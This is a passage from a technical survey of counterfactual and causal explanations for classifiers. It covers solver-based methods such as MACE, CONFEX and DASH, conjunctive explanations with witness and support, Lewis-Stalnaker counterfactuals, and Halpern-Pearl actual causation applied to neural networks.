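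The neural networks had two hidden layers of 10 units, and the only method compared with MACE on them was a search of the dataset for the nearest person with the other prediction. Under L1 distance, MACE's answers were on average 92% closer than the search's on Adult, 85% on Credit and 3% on COMPAS. COMPAS has few features, so the dataset probably already contains close neighbours. The gains on Adult and Credit are impressive as optimisation, but nothing ensures that MACE's answer has a combination of features that occurs in reality, as the person found in the dataset does.

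MACE's main weakness was speed. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) report that its SMT solver might never finish on a network of just 20 units. They made the problem easier by searching close to the instance first, where each ReLU's input can vary only a little. Their search starts with a tiny distance and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual, then narrows the distance by binary search. At each step it computes new bounds for every ReLU.

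In the running network, the ReLU receives −1 at the instance (0, 0, 0). If each feature may move by at most 0.4, the ReLU receives at most −0.2, so it is certainly off and the solver no longer has to consider the case where it is on.

Mohammadi and colleagues built three methods on this idea:

- MIP-SAT removes the ReLUs whose case is settled and gives the rest of the problem to an SMT solver.
- MIP-EXP gives the bounds to a MILP solver, which pushes the score towards the other class and stops at the first input that crosses over.
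- MIP-OBJ skips the step-by-step search and minimises the distance directly, with the looser bounds that hold over the whole feature space.

On networks with two layers of 10 units, they were much faster than MACE and found about equally close inputs. The two pure MILP methods also solved cases that neither SMT-based method could, such as the Adult dataset with L2 distance. MIP-OBJ was faster than DiCE, a gradient-based method without guarantees, and found closer inputs, although DiCE scaled better with network size.

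In practice, the guarantee weakened as networks grew, because numerical errors sometimes led the solver to return no answer or one farther from the original input than necessary. MIP-EXP gave more stable distances than MIP-OBJ, and Mohammadi and colleagues see having two methods as a way to check results.

### Further demands as constraints

The nearest counterfactual input may be useless to the person concerned. An applicant can't become younger, for example. Solvers can handle many such demands as additional constraints:

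- A feature that can't change keeps its value: xᵢ = vᵢ.
- A feature that can only rise, such as age, satisfies xᵢ ≥ vᵢ.
- A feature with several categories becomes one binary variable per category, and these must add up to 1. This stops the solver from returning someone who is half married and half divorced.
- For sparsity, the binary variables that record which features change may add up to at most a chosen number.

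How much a constraint increases the smallest distance depends on the metric. If x3 can't change in the running example, x2 has to exceed 0.5 by itself. The smallest L1 distance is still 0.5, but the smallest L∞ distance doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

Karimi and colleagues measured this effect for age, using a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. They selected the people whose nearest counterfactual input had a different age, then searched again with age fixed.

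| Distance | Share of people whose answer changed their age | Average increase in distance with age fixed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| L1 | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| L∞ | 84.4% | 32.8% |

Many of the original answers required people to become younger. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age, which may be unfair. The L1 result is good evidence for this, since avoiding a change in age doubled the distance. The 84.4% for L∞ is weaker evidence than it looks, because L∞ counts only the largest change. Smaller changes do not increase the distance, so an answer may change age even when age hardly affects the prediction.

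The constraints may also rule out every counterfactual. If x2 and x3 are fixed in the running example, every remaining input is in class 0, because these two features form an abductive explanation. A solver proves that no counterfactual exists, which a search can't establish just by failing to find one. It is important for an applicant to know that nothing within their control would have changed the decision.

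Offering several different answers lets people choose one that suits them. MACE does this by running again with a constraint that excludes its earlier answers. In one example, a logistic regression predicts that a borrower will default next month. His latest bill was $370 and he paid $40. With his age, sex and marital status fixed, MACE's suggestions include:

| Latest bill | Latest payment | University degree |
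|---|---|---|
| $368 | $1,448 | unchanged |
| $0 | $1,241 | unchanged |
| $0 | $390 | graduate |

Karimi and colleagues present the last suggestion as a matter of providing documents, which assumes that he already has the degree.

In this example, a new answer only had to differ from each earlier one in at least one feature. That is a weak requirement, as (1, 0, 0.501) and (1, 0, 0.502) would both qualify in the running example. Mohammadi and colleagues instead require a minimum distance between answers. If the first answer is (1, 0, 0.501) and the next must differ from it by a total of at least 1, the solver can return (1, 0.501, 0), which is no farther from the instance. Usually, though, more diverse answers are farther from the instance, and each additional answer takes longer to compute.

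### Just across the boundary

The main objection to seeking the nearest counterfactual input is that it is almost by definition a bad one. When features vary continuously, it must lie at the boundary between the classes, because otherwise a small step back towards the instance would give a closer one. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONFEX* that minimising distance alone often produces inputs that resemble adversarial examples. Such an input may have feature values that no real person could have. The nearest counterfactual is also fragile, because a slight change to the network can reverse the decision. Suppose an applicant raises x3 to 0.501 as advised, but the bank has meanwhile retrained the network, moving its constant from −0.5 to −0.51. The score is now −0.009, and the bank refuses the applicant again.

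One way to reduce fragility is to require that the decision stay the same under small changes to the network. Jiang, Leofante, Rago and Toni do this by giving each weight and constant an interval instead of a single value. A counterfactual input is robust if every network within the intervals assigns it the new class. Unknown weights normally make the constraints non-linear, but here the input is known and a ReLU's output is never negative. The product of an uncertain weight and a ReLU's output therefore lies between two linear bounds.

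Suppose each of the six weights and constants in the running network may shift by 0.01. If only x3 changes, the worst-case score is 0.99 × x3 − 0.51, so x3 has to exceed 0.515. If only x2 changes, it has to exceed 0.54, because its effect on the score passes through two uncertain weights and an uncertain constant. The two options were equally good under L1 before, but now changing x3 is better.

This guarantee covers small updates. It is much less useful if the bank trains a new network from scratch, since two networks can make similar decisions with completely different weights.

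People may also miss the target slightly. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Maragno and colleagues that returns a whole region of counterfactual inputs, so that the decision still changes despite small deviations. If every feature in the running example may end up 0.05 away from its intended value, x3 needs a target above 0.55. If x2 changes instead, it needs a target above 0.6, because x1 may also be off by 0.05.

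Neither kind of robustness makes an input realistic. DACE, which Kanamori and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this with a distance measure that combines a penalty for outliers with the Mahalanobis distance, which is smaller for changes that follow the correlations in the data. Justin and colleagues describe DACE as a MILP method that keeps counterfactual inputs close to the data distribution and accounts for how features interact.

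Suppose x2 and x3 have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. Raising x3 alone by 0.5 then counts as a change about 3.2 times as large as raising both by 0.25, compared with 1.4 times under the ordinary L2 distance. The original work dealt with simpler models than neural networks. An answer with a low total of distance and penalty can still be unrealistic, because a large reduction in distance can outweigh the penalty.

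### Requiring confidence near real data

CONFEX turns plausibility into a constraint. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible classes. The method measures the classifier's errors on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, then uses them to compute a threshold for including a class in the set. If new examples come from the same source, the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

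Bilkhoo and colleagues accept a counterfactual input only if its set contains only the desired class. Their error measure is a difference between the network's outputs for the classes, so they can encode it in a MILP. In the running example, the constraint might require a score above 0.1 instead of 0, which would raise the smallest L1 distance from 0.5 to 0.6.

So a single threshold only pushes the answer further past the boundary, and the answer can still be far from any data. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to it either, because that guarantee is an average over examples drawn the same way as the labelled ones, and the solver searches for its input instead of sampling it. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore compute local thresholds. CONFEX-Tree divides the feature space into small boxes in advance and gives each box a threshold based on the labelled examples inside it. If an input is too far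 from the centre of its box's examples, the threshold becomes infinite. Every class then belongs to the set, so the solver has to search elsewhere.

The results below are for neural networks on two of the four datasets. Plausibility measures how well an input fits among the data of its new class, and higher is better. Sensitivity measures how much the answer changes when the instance changes slightly, and lower is better.

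| Dataset | Constraint | Distance | Plausibility | Sensitivity (in tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | new class only | 0.02 | 0.38 | 41.83 |
| | single threshold | 0.03 | 0.36 | 15.70 |
| | local thresholds | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| German credit | new class only | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| | single threshold | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | local thresholds | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Local thresholds roughly doubled plausibility on both datasets, while the single threshold didn't improve it and, on German credit, reduced it. On the housing data, however, local thresholds gave answers ten times farther from the original input. Bilkhoo and colleagues report results for the box size that gave the best plausibility, so these figures somewhat overstate the benefit. With larger boxes, plausibility falls back towards the single-threshold result.

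The local guarantee is only approximate. It holds on average over examples drawn from a box, and unless the inputs are discrete, no method can give an exact guarantee for every input without assumptions about the data. Bilkhoo and colleagues checked the guarantee on real examples by choosing, for each instance, the closest test example that met the constraint. The sets contained the true class less often than the target rate with a single threshold, but came close to the target or reached it with small boxes. When the researchers required 99% and used small boxes, however, no test example met the constraint.

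### Searching without a solver

Exact methods spend much of their time proving that nothing closer exists. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, present a search that leaves out the proof and the solver. It keeps up to 16 promising inputs that still have the old class, and in each of 10 rounds it generates new inputs from them in three ways:

1. It changes one feature at a time. The weights limit how fast each feature can change the score, which gives the smallest step that could possibly reach the boundary.
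2. It changes several features at once, in the direction that the gradient indicates.
3. It applies directions found elsewhere to the original instance, because a ReLU that is off at the instance may be on a little farther away.

It adjusts every new input to respect constraints such as fixed features and valid categories. Finally, it moves the best answer as close to the instance as it can.

For L∞ on the running network, the gradient at (1, 0, 0) may be nonzero only for x3, because the ReLU's input is exactly 0. DASH can still try a half step to (1, 0, 0.25). In the next round, changing x2 alone by just over 0.25 gives a nearest counterfactual input.

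Pal and colleagues ran 9,000 searches on four tabular datasets, with networks of 2 to 32 layers and 64 units per layer. DASH found a valid answer in 99.4% of cases, typically in 0.06 seconds. In 94.6% of cases, its answer was within 5% of the best answer found by DASH or any of nine other heuristic methods. The next best method came that close in 41.1% of cases.

That comparison doesn't show how close the answers are to the true optimum. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that exact methods are useful here even when they don't scale, because the optima they find on smaller problems can be used to judge heuristics. Pal and colleagues had 3,448 cases with a proved optimum, and DASH came within 1% of it in 82.7% of them. These are probably the easier cases, because an exact solver finished each one within 60 seconds.

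For L1, they compared DASH with MIP-EXP on 600 cases at each of three depths:

| Layers | MIP-EXP: valid answer | MIP-EXP: proved nearest | MIP-EXP: median time | DASH: valid answer | DASH: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2 s | 99.7% | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 s (limit) | 99.5% | 0.05 s |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 s (limit) | 99.2% | 0.07 s |

Eight layers of 64 units is still a very small network, and the exact method already fails on most cases.

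DASH also has difficulty with larger inputs. Pal and colleagues tested it on gene-expression data with a network of more than 100,000 parameters, compared with about 18,000 in the largest test by Mohammadi and colleagues. For L1, DASH came within 5% of the best known answer in about 71% of cases, compared with 29% for the next best method. For L2 and L∞, an adapted adversarial attack did better, coming within 5% every time. On digit images with 784 pixels, another attack succeeded in at least 97% of cases under every distance, while DASH succeeded in 45% to 61%. DASH's advantage is clearest on tabular data, where attacks designed for images often break the constraints on categories and fixed features.

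The objection about the boundary also applies to DASH, because it minimises distance too. For eight-layer networks on the Adult data, Pal and colleagues looked at the five training examples nearest to each L1 answer. In the median case, the network put none of them in the new class.

When DASH finds no valid counterfactual, its user can't tell whether one exists. MIP-EXP proved that four of the test instances had none under the constraints. DASH found none for those four, but it also found none in some other cases.

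Pal and colleagues suggest combining DASH's answers with proved lower bounds. A solver could start with a close answer from DASH and would then only have to prove that nothing closer exists, though this is the harder part of the work. With four layers, MIP-EXP found valid answers in 81% of cases but proved optimality in fewer than half of all cases.

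## Counterfactual statements that are guaranteed to hold

A counterfactual input such as (1, 0, 0.6) is a point in the feature space, but people usually turn it into the statement "if x3 had been 0.6, the class would have been 1". Philosophers call such statements counterfactual conditionals and have studied what makes them true. By their standards, a single counterfactual input establishes little. A solver can establish more, but the explanation gets longer.

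### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular account of counterfactuals around 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a simplified version, in which "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and for Lewis the closest worlds are those most similar to the actual one.

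Distant worlds don't count because almost any ordinary statement has exceptions somewhere. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room. The match would not have lit without oxygen in the room, but a world like that differs from ours more than striking the match requires. A true conditional can therefore become false when we add to its "if" part, as in "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit."

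Stalnaker assumed that there is always one closest world, while Lewis allowed several to tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* lists this as their first point of disagreement. Ties between inputs are very common, so checking one input does not settle every conditional about a classifier, as it would if Stalnaker's assumption held.

### Inputs as worlds

In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, Liu and Lorini apply Lewis's version to classifiers with binary features. Each possible input is a world, and the instance is the actual world. The closest inputs are those that differ from the instance in the fewest features.

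Here are four conditionals about the Boolean version of the running classifier, where the class is 1 if x3 is 1 or if x1 and x2 are both 1. The instance is (1, 0, 0).

| Statement | Closest inputs | Their classes | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If x2 were 1, the class would be 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| If x2 were 1 and x1 were 0, the class would be 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | no |
| If x2 or x3 were 1, the class would be 1 | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 1, 1 | yes |
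| If x1 were 0 or x2 were 1, the class would be 1 | (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | no |

The second statement fails in the same way as the example of the match without oxygen. The fourth fails because two inputs are tied for closest and only one of them is in class 1.

For two-valued features, Liu and Lorini prove that if a set of features is a contrastive explanation, then "if all these features had their other value, the class would be different" is true on this account. Their example is Alice, a woman who has a job and rents her home. A bank's classifier accepts only people who have a job and are either male or home owners, so it rejects her. Her sex and her renting are each a contrastive explanation, so "if Alice were male, the bank would accept her" and "if Alice owned her home, the bank would accept her" are both true. The converse fails. In the running classifier, "if x2 and x3 were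 both 1, the class would be 1" is true, but {x2, x3} isn't a contrastive explanation because either change alone is enough.

Once a feature has more than two values, a contrastive explanation no longer guarantees the corresponding counterfactual statement. In the real-valued network, {x2} is still a contrastive explanation for (1, 0, 0). But "if x2 were different, the class would be different" is false, because the closest inputs with a different x2 include (1, 0.1, 0), which is in class 0. The contrastive explanation only required one of them to be in class 1. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) calls such explanations useless to a person, since they guarantee that some change works without specifying which.

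Giving a value helps because a single counterfactual input can then prove the statement. For example, "If x2 were 0.6, the class would be 1" is true because (1, 0.6, 0), the only closest input with that value, has class 1. However, the statement leaves out the other changes that would have worked equally well.

Whether a conditional is true can also depend on how we measure distance. If distance is the number of changed features, the conditional "if the class were 1, x2 and x3 would both be different" is false, because the closest inputs in class 1 change only one of the two. If distance is the largest change to any single feature, the conditional is true, because (1, 0.26, 0.26) is in class 1 and any input that gets there by changing only one of x2 and x3 is farther away. Philosophers have long objected that "most similar" is vague. Counting changed features removes the vagueness, but it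 is only one possible measure.

### Listing every closest input

A complete answer can list all the closest inputs in another class. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues defined a closest-world explanation as this list, joined by "or". For the Boolean classifier, the list contains (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and it shortens to "x2 = 1 or x3 = 1".

Someone who reads "if x2 or x3 were 1" will assume that either change is enough. In a closest-world explanation, that inference is safe because all the alternatives are equally close, so the whole statement is true only if each of them is in another class. The inference isn't safe for conditionals in general. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spain wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War but preferred the Axis to the Allies. It is then true that Spain would have chosen the Axis if it had joined either side, but false that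 it would have chosen the Axis if it had joined the Allies.

However, the list can be very long. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to compute it for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles on 21 tabular datasets, with a limit of five minutes per prediction. They used trees because a tree only compares features with thresholds, which divide each feature's range into finitely many intervals. Even so, 428 lists were unfinished after five minutes. The finished lists had a median of 19 entries and an average of 118, and the longest had 17,697.

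For a neural network with real-valued inputs, the list is usually infinite. In the running network, it contains (1, x2, 0) for every x2 above 0.5 and (1, 0, x3) for every x3 above 0.5. These two ranges summarise the list, but the list for a larger network may have no short summary.

Even a complete list covers only the closest inputs. "If x2 were 1, the class would be 1" is true at (1, 0, 0), but it doesn't help an applicant whose x1 falls to 0 before x2 changes.

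### Changed features, witness and support

The conjunctive counterfactual explanation of Ignatiev and colleagues gives up the idea of closeness and guarantees a whole region instead. It has three parts:

- The changed features are a set of features that take new values.
- The witness is an input in another class that differs from the instance only on the changed features, and so supplies their new values.
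- The support is a set of features that must keep the instance's values.

Every input with the witness's values on the changed features and the instance's values on the support is guaranteed to have the witness's class, whatever values its other features take. A weaker version only guarantees that the class differs from the instance's.

The running network has two such explanations for (1, 0, 0):

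| Changed feature | Witness | Support | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | (1, 0, 1) | none | If x3 were 1, the class would be 1, whatever x1 and x2 were |
| x2 | (1, 1, 0) | x1 | If x2 were 1 and x1 stayed at 1, the class would be 1, whatever x3 was |

In the first case, the ReLU's output can't be negative, so the score is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the second, the ReLU returns 1 and the score is 0.5 + x3. The second explanation must include x1 in its support because (0, 1, 0) is in class 0, and the applicant wasn't warned of this.

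These statements hold for every input that satisfies the "if" part, however far it is from the original input. Philosophers call this a strict conditional, an older analysis of counterfactuals that Lewis and Stalnaker rejected. Adding conditions to the "if" part of a true strict conditional never makes it false, so a person can rely on the statement while features it doesn't mention change.

Philosophers looked beyond strict conditionals partly because ordinary speakers leave most of the necessary conditions unstated. For the match, these include oxygen, dryness, little wind and enough friction. Nelson Goodman observed in 1947 that nobody knows how to specify such conditions without relying on other counterfactuals. A classifier has a fixed list of features, so a solver can work out which ones the statement depends on, and these features are called the support.

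### The construction

The method combines two procedures from earlier sections:

1. Find a contrastive explanation by deletion, and keep the input in another class that the solver returned. The features in the explanation are the changed features, and the input is the witness.
2. Find an abductive explanation of the witness. Keep the changed features fixed throughout and try to free only the others.
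3. The features that remain fixed, apart from the changed ones, are the support.

For the running network, suppose step 1 returns {x2} with the witness (1, 1, 0). Step 2 first frees x1 while holding x2 at 1 and x3 at 0. The solver finds (0, 1, 0) in class 0, so x1 must stay fixed. Step 2 then frees x3 while holding x1 and x2 at 1. The solver finds no input in class 0, so x3 can stay free. The abductive explanation of the witness is therefore {x1, x2}, and the support is {x1}.

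If step 1 returns {x3} with the witness (1, 0, 1), the solver can free both x1 and x2, and the support is empty.

Step 2 would fail if an abductive explanation of the witness could leave out a changed feature. To rule this out, Ignatiev and colleagues suppose that a set S of features guarantees the witness's class but omits a changed feature. They then build a new input that takes the witness's values on S and the instance's values everywhere else.

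- The new input agrees with the witness on S, so it has the witness's class.
- It differs from the instance on some of the changed features but not on all of them, because S omits one.

Every set of features that guarantees the witness's class must contain all the changed features, because otherwise fewer changes would have been enough and the contrastive explanation would not be minimal. Every input, including the witness, has at least one abductive explanation, so any contrastive explanation can be extended to a set that guarantees its witness's class.

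The changed features in these explanations are therefore exactly the contrastive explanations. The new method adds the values those features should take and the features that have to stay as they are.

The choice of witness affects the support. Take the instance (1, 0, 0.3), whose score is −0.2. Raising x2 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.1 and changes the class, but the class changes back if x3 falls to 0 or x1 falls to 0.5. The support is therefore {x1, x3}, and the explanation covers only the witness. Raising x2 to 1 instead gives a score of 0.8. Now x3 can take any value, and the support shrinks to {x1}. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore include an optional step that searches for the witness with the largest margin among those that change the same features. For a ReLU network, this takes one extra MILP call.

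A larger margin usually means a larger change, so the nearest counterfactual input tends to need the most support.

### What an explanation can't have all at once

Amgoud and Cooper study which properties counterfactual explanations can combine, for classifiers whose features have finitely many values. They define nine properties, which they call axioms, and find seven combinations that no method can satisfy. One of these impossible combinations consists of three requirements that all sound reasonable:

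- Success: every instance gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the instance doesn't have.
- Strong validity: every input with the explanation's values has a different class from the instance.

An explanation that lists only changed values can't always guarantee the new class. Suppose a classifier has two binary features and outputs class 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and the instance is (0, 0), in class 0. "x1 = 1" isn't strongly valid because (1, 1) is also in class 0, and "x2 = 1" fails for the same reason. Changing both features to 1 gives (1, 1), so that fails too. An explanation that guarantees class 1 therefore has to include a value that stays the same, such as "x2 = 0" in "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0". A conjunctive explanation includes such values through its support.

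Amgoud and Cooper also prove that different sets of axioms lead to five types of explanation. The last column gives the smallest explanations for the Boolean running classifier and the instance (1, 0, 0).

| Type | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | any input that lacks one of these values has a different class | x3 = 0 |
| Local necessary | changing exactly these values of the instance, to anything else, changes the class | x2 = 0; x3 = 0 |
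| Global sufficient | any input with these values has a different class | x3 = 1; x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | the same, using only values the instance lacks | x3 = 1 |
| Local sufficient, credulous | putting these values into the instance changes the class | x2 = 1; x3 = 1 |

All methods that return the nearest counterfactual input belong to the last type, whatever distance measure they use. Methods of this type always provide an answer, but their guarantee covers only one input.

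The global sufficient explanations in the table are the two earlier conjunctive explanations, with both their changed and kept values. Amgoud and Cooper prove in general that removing the values the instance already has from a global sufficient explanation leaves a credulous one, and that every credulous explanation arises this way. A conjunctive explanation is related to its changed features in the same way. Their theorem allows the global explanation to be a complete input, which covers only that input, whereas the solver-based construction removes as much of it as possible.

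They conclude that necessary explanations suit people best, because one short statement such as "if x3 were not 0" covers every alternative value. They base this on psychological research showing that people prefer concise explanations, and did not test the five types on people. Necessary explanations often don't exist, and they are rarer when features have many values. In the real-valued version of the running example network, changing x2 from 0 to 0.1 doesn't change the class, so "x2 = 0" no longer qualifies, and neither does "x3 = 0".

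### How large the explanations are

Ignatiev and colleagues computed conjunctive explanations for the same 3,755 instances with both tree ensembles and ReLU networks. The networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 parameters. The datasets had between 7 and 60 features, about 27 on average. Every computation finished. The figures are averages. The full certificate consists of the changed features and the support.

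| | Tree ensembles | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Support | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Full certificate | 10.2 | 22.6 |
| Free features | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| Seconds | 2.1 | 0.3 |

This is a good result for the trees. Listing the closest inputs took at least 52 seconds on average, counting each unfinished run as five minutes. The share of free features is somewhat inflated, though, because some models ignore many of their features. On one dataset, the ensemble used only one of 58 features, so the other 57 were automatically free. Of the features the models used, 48.9% were free.

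For the networks, the guarantee is much weaker in practice. A typical explanation requires a person to change one or two features and keep about 20 others exactly as they are, which offers little protection to an applicant whose circumstances will change over a year. In more than a fifth of cases no feature is free to vary, so the explanation establishes no more than running the network on the witness would.

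Part of the problem was the choice of witness, since about 35% of the witnesses were almost exactly on the decision boundary. Looking for a better witness took 4 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of certificates that covered only the witness to 11.8%. But the average certificate still had 21.4 features. Ordinary abductive explanations of these networks had 19.7, so the size is mostly due to the networks, whose decisions depend on many features.

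The results also varied widely between datasets. With the better witnesses, 88.9% of the features were free on one nine-feature dataset, while on another nine-feature dataset two thirds of the explanations covered only the witness.

Ignatiev and colleagues then compared their method with three others that return a single counterfactual input. They set DiCE to sample at random and then undo unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres samples at increasing distances from the instance, and the method of Wachter and colleagues minimises a combination of distance and prediction error. The percentages show how often the conjunctive explanation changed no more features than the other method.

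| Method | Trees: features changed | Trees: conjunctive changed no more | Networks: features changed | Networks: conjunctive changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.1 | 79.9% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 95.3% | 9.8 | 97.2% |
| Wachter | 20.6 | 100% | 20.1 | 99.7% |

The comparison with Wachter's method means little, because that method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE is the serious competitor. On the networks, it changed as few features on average as the conjunctive explanations did, and on one dataset it changed 4.2 features where they changed 6.1. DiCE can change fewer because deletion finds a set of changes from which none can be removed, but a different set may be smaller.

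A solver can also add a regional guarantee to a single input from any of these methods, since it can compute an abductive explanation for any input. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried this. On the networks, DiCE's inputs with an abductive explanation added had 22.1% of their features free, compared with 22.2% for conjunctive explanations with improved witnesses, and in both cases 11.8% covered only one input. So the regional guarantee comes from the abductive step, regardless of how the counterfactual input is found.

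With the conjunctive method, every suggested change is also necessary. For 9.2% of DiCE's inputs on the networks, and 22.6% on the trees, the abductive explanation left out at least one of the features that DiCE had changed. Ignatiev and colleagues think this limits how useful the combination is. However, it seems easy to repair, because if the guarantee holds whatever value a feature takes, the person can leave that feature unchanged.

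## What causal claim an explanation makes

"If your savings had been higher, you would have got the loan" can be a claim about a network or about the world. The claim about the network is that a higher number in the savings field would have produced a different output, which a solver can prove from the weights alone. The claim about the world is that the applicant would have got the loan by saving more, given everything else that saving more would have changed. To prove this, the solver would also need a model of how income, savings and the other features affect one another.

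### Networks as causal models

A structural causal model describes causes with equations. Its exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that computes its value from other variables. The equations are directional, so "Savings = 0.3 × income + deposit" means that a change in income changes savings, but not the reverse. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

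We can write the running network as a model of this kind. Outside factors set x1, x2 and x3, and one equation computes the class from them. To intervene on x2, we enter a different number for it. For most systems, the hard part is discovering the equations, but for a trained network we can read them off the weights.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* treats a classifier as a causal system with only an input and an output layer, and argues that many disputes about causation don't arise in such a simple system. On this reading, an abductive explanation means that no intervention on the features outside the explanation changes the decision, and a contrastive explanation means that some intervention on the features in it does.

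### When a feature value is an actual cause

The but-for test, familiar from law, counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, retell a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

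Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by holding some other facts fixed. For example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea as but-for causation under some suitable condition.

There are three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. According to *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), Halpern prefers the most recent, the "modified" definition of 2015. It counts the values of a set of variables X as an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

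1. X actually has these values, and the outcome actually occurs.
2. There are other values for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome disappears when X takes the new values and W stays at its actual values.
3. No proper subset of X satisfies condition 2.

The set W is the contingency. In the bottle example, it contains the fact that Billy's rock missed.

When a classifier's inputs don't affect one another, intervening on the features in X leaves all the other features at their actual values, so holding some of them fixed adds nothing and W can be empty. Condition 2 then requires an input that agrees with the instance outside X and belongs to another class, which means that changing the features in X can change the decision. Condition 3 requires X to be minimal, so the actual causes among the inputs are exactly the contrastive explanations. For the instance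 (1, 0, 0), "x2 = 0" and "x3 = 0" are each an actual cause of class 0, but "x1 = 1" is not.

An abductive explanation corresponds to what Halpern calls a sufficient cause. Setting the values in a sufficient cause must produce the outcome in every context, meaning for all values of the exogenous variables, and no value in it may be superfluous. At least one of the values must also belong to an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that this last requirement holds when the inputs are independent and can take every combination of values, provided that some combination leads to a different outcome.

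Actual causes and sufficient causes can be very different. If three people all vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, each vote is sufficient by itself, so there are three abductive explanations. The only actual cause is all three votes together, because the candidate loses only if all three people abstain. Someone who asks why the candidate won could reasonably want either answer.

The match between causes and contrastive explanations also depends on leaving the hidden units out of the model. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the score

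0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x).

The two ReLUs always add up to 1, so the score is always −0.5 and the class is always 0. There is no contrastive explanation, because no value of x changes the class. But if the causal model includes the two ReLUs as variables, x = 1 is still an actual cause of class 0. At x = 1, the ReLUs return 1 and 0. If we hold the second at 0 and set x to 0, the score becomes 0.5 and the class changes.

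*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives a hiring example with the same structure. Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious, so nobody gets the job. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, yet each applicant's religion (or lack of it) is the reason for the rejection. A solver that compares only inputs and outputs would miss this kind of discrimination.

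### Older definitions and degrees of responsibility

The definitions give different results in the running example if each feature can change by at most 0.3. Changing x2 or x3 alone then cannot change the class, but changing both to 0.3 gives (1, 0.3, 0.3), which is in class 1. Under the modified definition, "x2 = 0" is not an actual cause, because the contingency can only hold x3 at its actual value of 0. The actual cause is the pair "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0", which is also the only contrastive explanation.

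Older versions of the definition allow the contingency to take values that never occurred. For x2, the argument goes like this:

1. Raise x3 to 0.3. The score is −0.2 and the class is still 0.
2. With x3 at 0.3, raise x2 to 0.3 as well. The score is 0.1 and the class is 1.

So "x2 = 0" is an actual cause by itself, with the change to x3 as its contingency, and "x3 = 0" is one for the same reason. The two definitions disagree less than they seem to, because *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) follows Halpern's convention that any part of a cause is also a cause. Both definitions therefore pick out x2 and x3 and leave out x1.

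Degrees of responsibility measure how much a feature contributes. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use the modified definition and give a feature the score 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a definition of the older kind and the score 1/(1 + n), where n is the size of the smallest contingency. In the running example the two formulas agree:

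| Limit on each change | Actual causes (modified definition) | Responsibility of x2 and of x3 | Responsibility of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | {x2, x3} | 1/2 | 0 |
| none | {x2} and {x3} | 1 | 0 |

Published formulas for responsibility sometimes differ. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) combines the modified definition with a formula that counts only the contingency. With the limit of 0.3, the pair {x2, x3} would get a responsibility of 1 under this formula because it needs no contingency.

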